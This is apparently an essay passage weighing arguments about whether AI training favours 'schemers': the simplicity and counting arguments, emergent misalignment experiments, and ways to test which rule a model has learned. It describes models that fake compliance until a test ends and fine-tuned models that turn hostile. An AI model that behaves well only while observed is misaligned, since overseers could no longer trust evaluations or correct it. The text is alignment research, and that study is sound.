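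Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that training may well favor schemers. Researchers don't understand well which kinds of models training favors, so he considers two scenarios. In one, the result depends heavily on the order in which a model learns things. In the other, training reaches much the same result whatever path it takes, and general biases, such as a bias toward simplicity, determine it.

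The simplicity argument belongs to the second scenario. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith explains that Hubinger adds up the complexity of a model's knowledge of the world, its procedure for choosing actions and its goal, and assumes that only the goal differs between models. An honest model needs the goal its developers specified, which may be complicated, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because complying for now would help it pursue that goal later. Training could therefore pick the simplest of these goals.

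Carlsmith doubts that a schemer would save many parameters by having a simpler goal than honesty. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes up at most a million parameters on average, a millionth of the model. The real saving should be far smaller, because a schemer also has to understand honesty to fake it. It differs from an honest model only in which concept it uses as a goal. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, specifying one takes 50 bits, which is 50 parameters out of a trillion at one parameter per bit.

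Whether 50 bits is small depends on why training prefers simplicity. If simple goals help by freeing parameters for other uses, then 50 parameters are negligible, as Carlsmith argues. But if each extra bit halves the probability that training finds a solution, as it halves a solution's share of the risk in the Occam bound, then 50 extra bits make a solution about 10¹⁵ times less likely. Nobody has measured the preferences of large-scale training nearly that precisely, and the choice of description language could change the bit count by more than 50.

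The comparison may also leave out part of a schemer's description length. As Carlsmith notes, a schemer has to reason about when to comply and when to defect, which may take parameters that an honest model doesn't need. If that reasoning took 60 bits to describe, it would outweigh a 50-bit advantage. Carlsmith also points out that the argument has an odd implication. If training searched for the simplest long-term goal, and that goal happened to be maximizing hydrogen, a model trained only to collect gold coins might end up with that goal instead.

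A related argument, based on counting, is that training will probably produce a schemer because many possible goals would lead a model to scheme and relatively few would lead it to comply honestly. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit the training set is 19,999 raised to the power of 99,999,008. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly every problem outside the training set, yet trained networks do generalize.

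The random-label experiments showed that networks can also represent functions that fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to fail in this way, and the resulting weights were close to those that ordinary training finds. Counting possible solutions is therefore useless unless we know how likely training is to reach each one.

This is a strong objection to the plain counting argument, but it doesn't show that training will find the intended goal. The networks in Belrose and Pope's examples generalized to new data much like their training data. An agent trained in CoinRun can also do well on new levels with the coin at the right, even though it has the wrong goal. A schemer would pass a test on held-out data for the same reason. Developers could also see overfitting on held-out data, and they had many years to find methods that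 avoid it.

Carlsmith prefers a looser version of the counting argument. A model could become a schemer in many ways, so he thinks the possibility is worth taking seriously unless there is some reason to think training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope answer that one could have said the same about overfitting. They also object to the simplicity argument. If "simple" means short in a language that gives short codes to likely solutions, then calling a schemer simple only restates that it is likely. If it means easy for networks to learn, they think the evidence is against scheming, because networks tend to learn functions that change little when the input changes slightly. A schemer would have to change its behavior completely in response to a subtle sign that it was no longer in training.

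The Alice and Bob model shows that a network can make such a switch in response to a one-letter label, though only after researchers trained it to. Counting and simplicity are also closely connected. If each extra bit halves a goal's probability, then about a million scheming goals, each 20 bits longer than the honest goal, are together as likely as the honest goal. Doing this calculation for a real model requires knowing how many such goals there are and how many bits each one takes to represent in the network.

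Belrose and Pope also doubt that a model has a separate goal to count or measure. They see a goal as a way of summarizing behavior. The CoinRun agent's actions and reward estimates implied different goals, which gives their view some support. Such a summary can still be useful. In Brown and Young's results, a few scores predicted most of an agent's choices between objects it had never had to choose between.

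### Emergent misalignment

The closest thing to a direct test of these ideas in language models is research on emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in general. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without disclosing them. The model then gave malicious advice and expressed hostility to humans in about 20% of its answers to selected questions unrelated to code. Training on similar code did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

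At least two rules fit the original training data. One is "write insecure code", and the other is "be harmful", of which insecure code is a special case. A follow-up paper, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026), asks why models learn the second. The researchers trained models on bad medical advice. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. They then compared the narrow solution with the general one in two ways:

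- Efficiency is how well a solution fits the training data for a given size of change to the weights. The general solution fitted better.
- Stability is how well a solution keeps working when researchers disturb the weights slightly. The general solution was more stable.

These results support the idea that training can produce a broad disposition even when a narrow rule would also fit the data. They also show that a developer can't assume what a model learns will apply only to the subject of the training examples. But the models did not hide their harmful behavior, so the experiments are not evidence that training favors scheming.

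Measurements of the size and stability of weight changes also do not show that the general disposition has a shorter description. The size of a weight change does not determine how many bits are needed to specify it. Changing one weight by 1 is a larger change, by the usual measure, than changing a million weights by 0.0001 each, but the second can take far more bits to specify. Stability is closer to description length, because weights that tolerate disturbance need less precision, which is how the bits-back code saves space. But converting stability into bits requires measuring the tolerance in every direction and choosing a prior. The result would also depend on the pretrained model, which had probably learned the general idea of a harmful character from its training text. For a network without that idea, the narrow rule might be easier to learn.

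### What to measure instead of a ratio

The most useful measurement is how a model behaves in cases where the plausible rules would lead to different behavior. For example, if an assistant is trained to follow a company's refund policy in conversations where doing so also pleases the customer, it may have learned to follow the policy or to please customers. A developer can test this by writing conversations in which the policy requires the assistant to refuse an angry customer a refund, and can report those results separately. If they were averaged with a million easy cases, failing all of a hundred hard ones would barely change the average.

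The developer can also add some of these conversations to the training data, in shares of 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and test each model on conflicts it hasn't trained on. This shows how much evidence the model needs to follow the intended rule. The tests should involve different kinds of conflict, since a model might learn only that angry customers are an exception.

To compare how easily a model learns the two rules, the developer can use Marty and colleagues' method, training one copy of the model on data where only the policy predicts the right answer and another on data where only the customer's wishes do. The excess description length of each run measures, in bits, how hard that rule is to learn for that model and training procedure. Both copies have to start from the same pretrained weights, because the measurement depends on what the model already knows. Repeating the procedure with the training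 stages in a different order would show whether the order affects the result, as it did for Brown and Young's agents.

These behavioral tests cannot rule out scheming, because a model that detects a test can behave well until the test is over. Changing the model's internal variables can provide further evidence. If changing the variable that tracks the customer's approval changes the assistant's decision, the assistant is using approval to decide, even if every answer it gave in training followed the policy.
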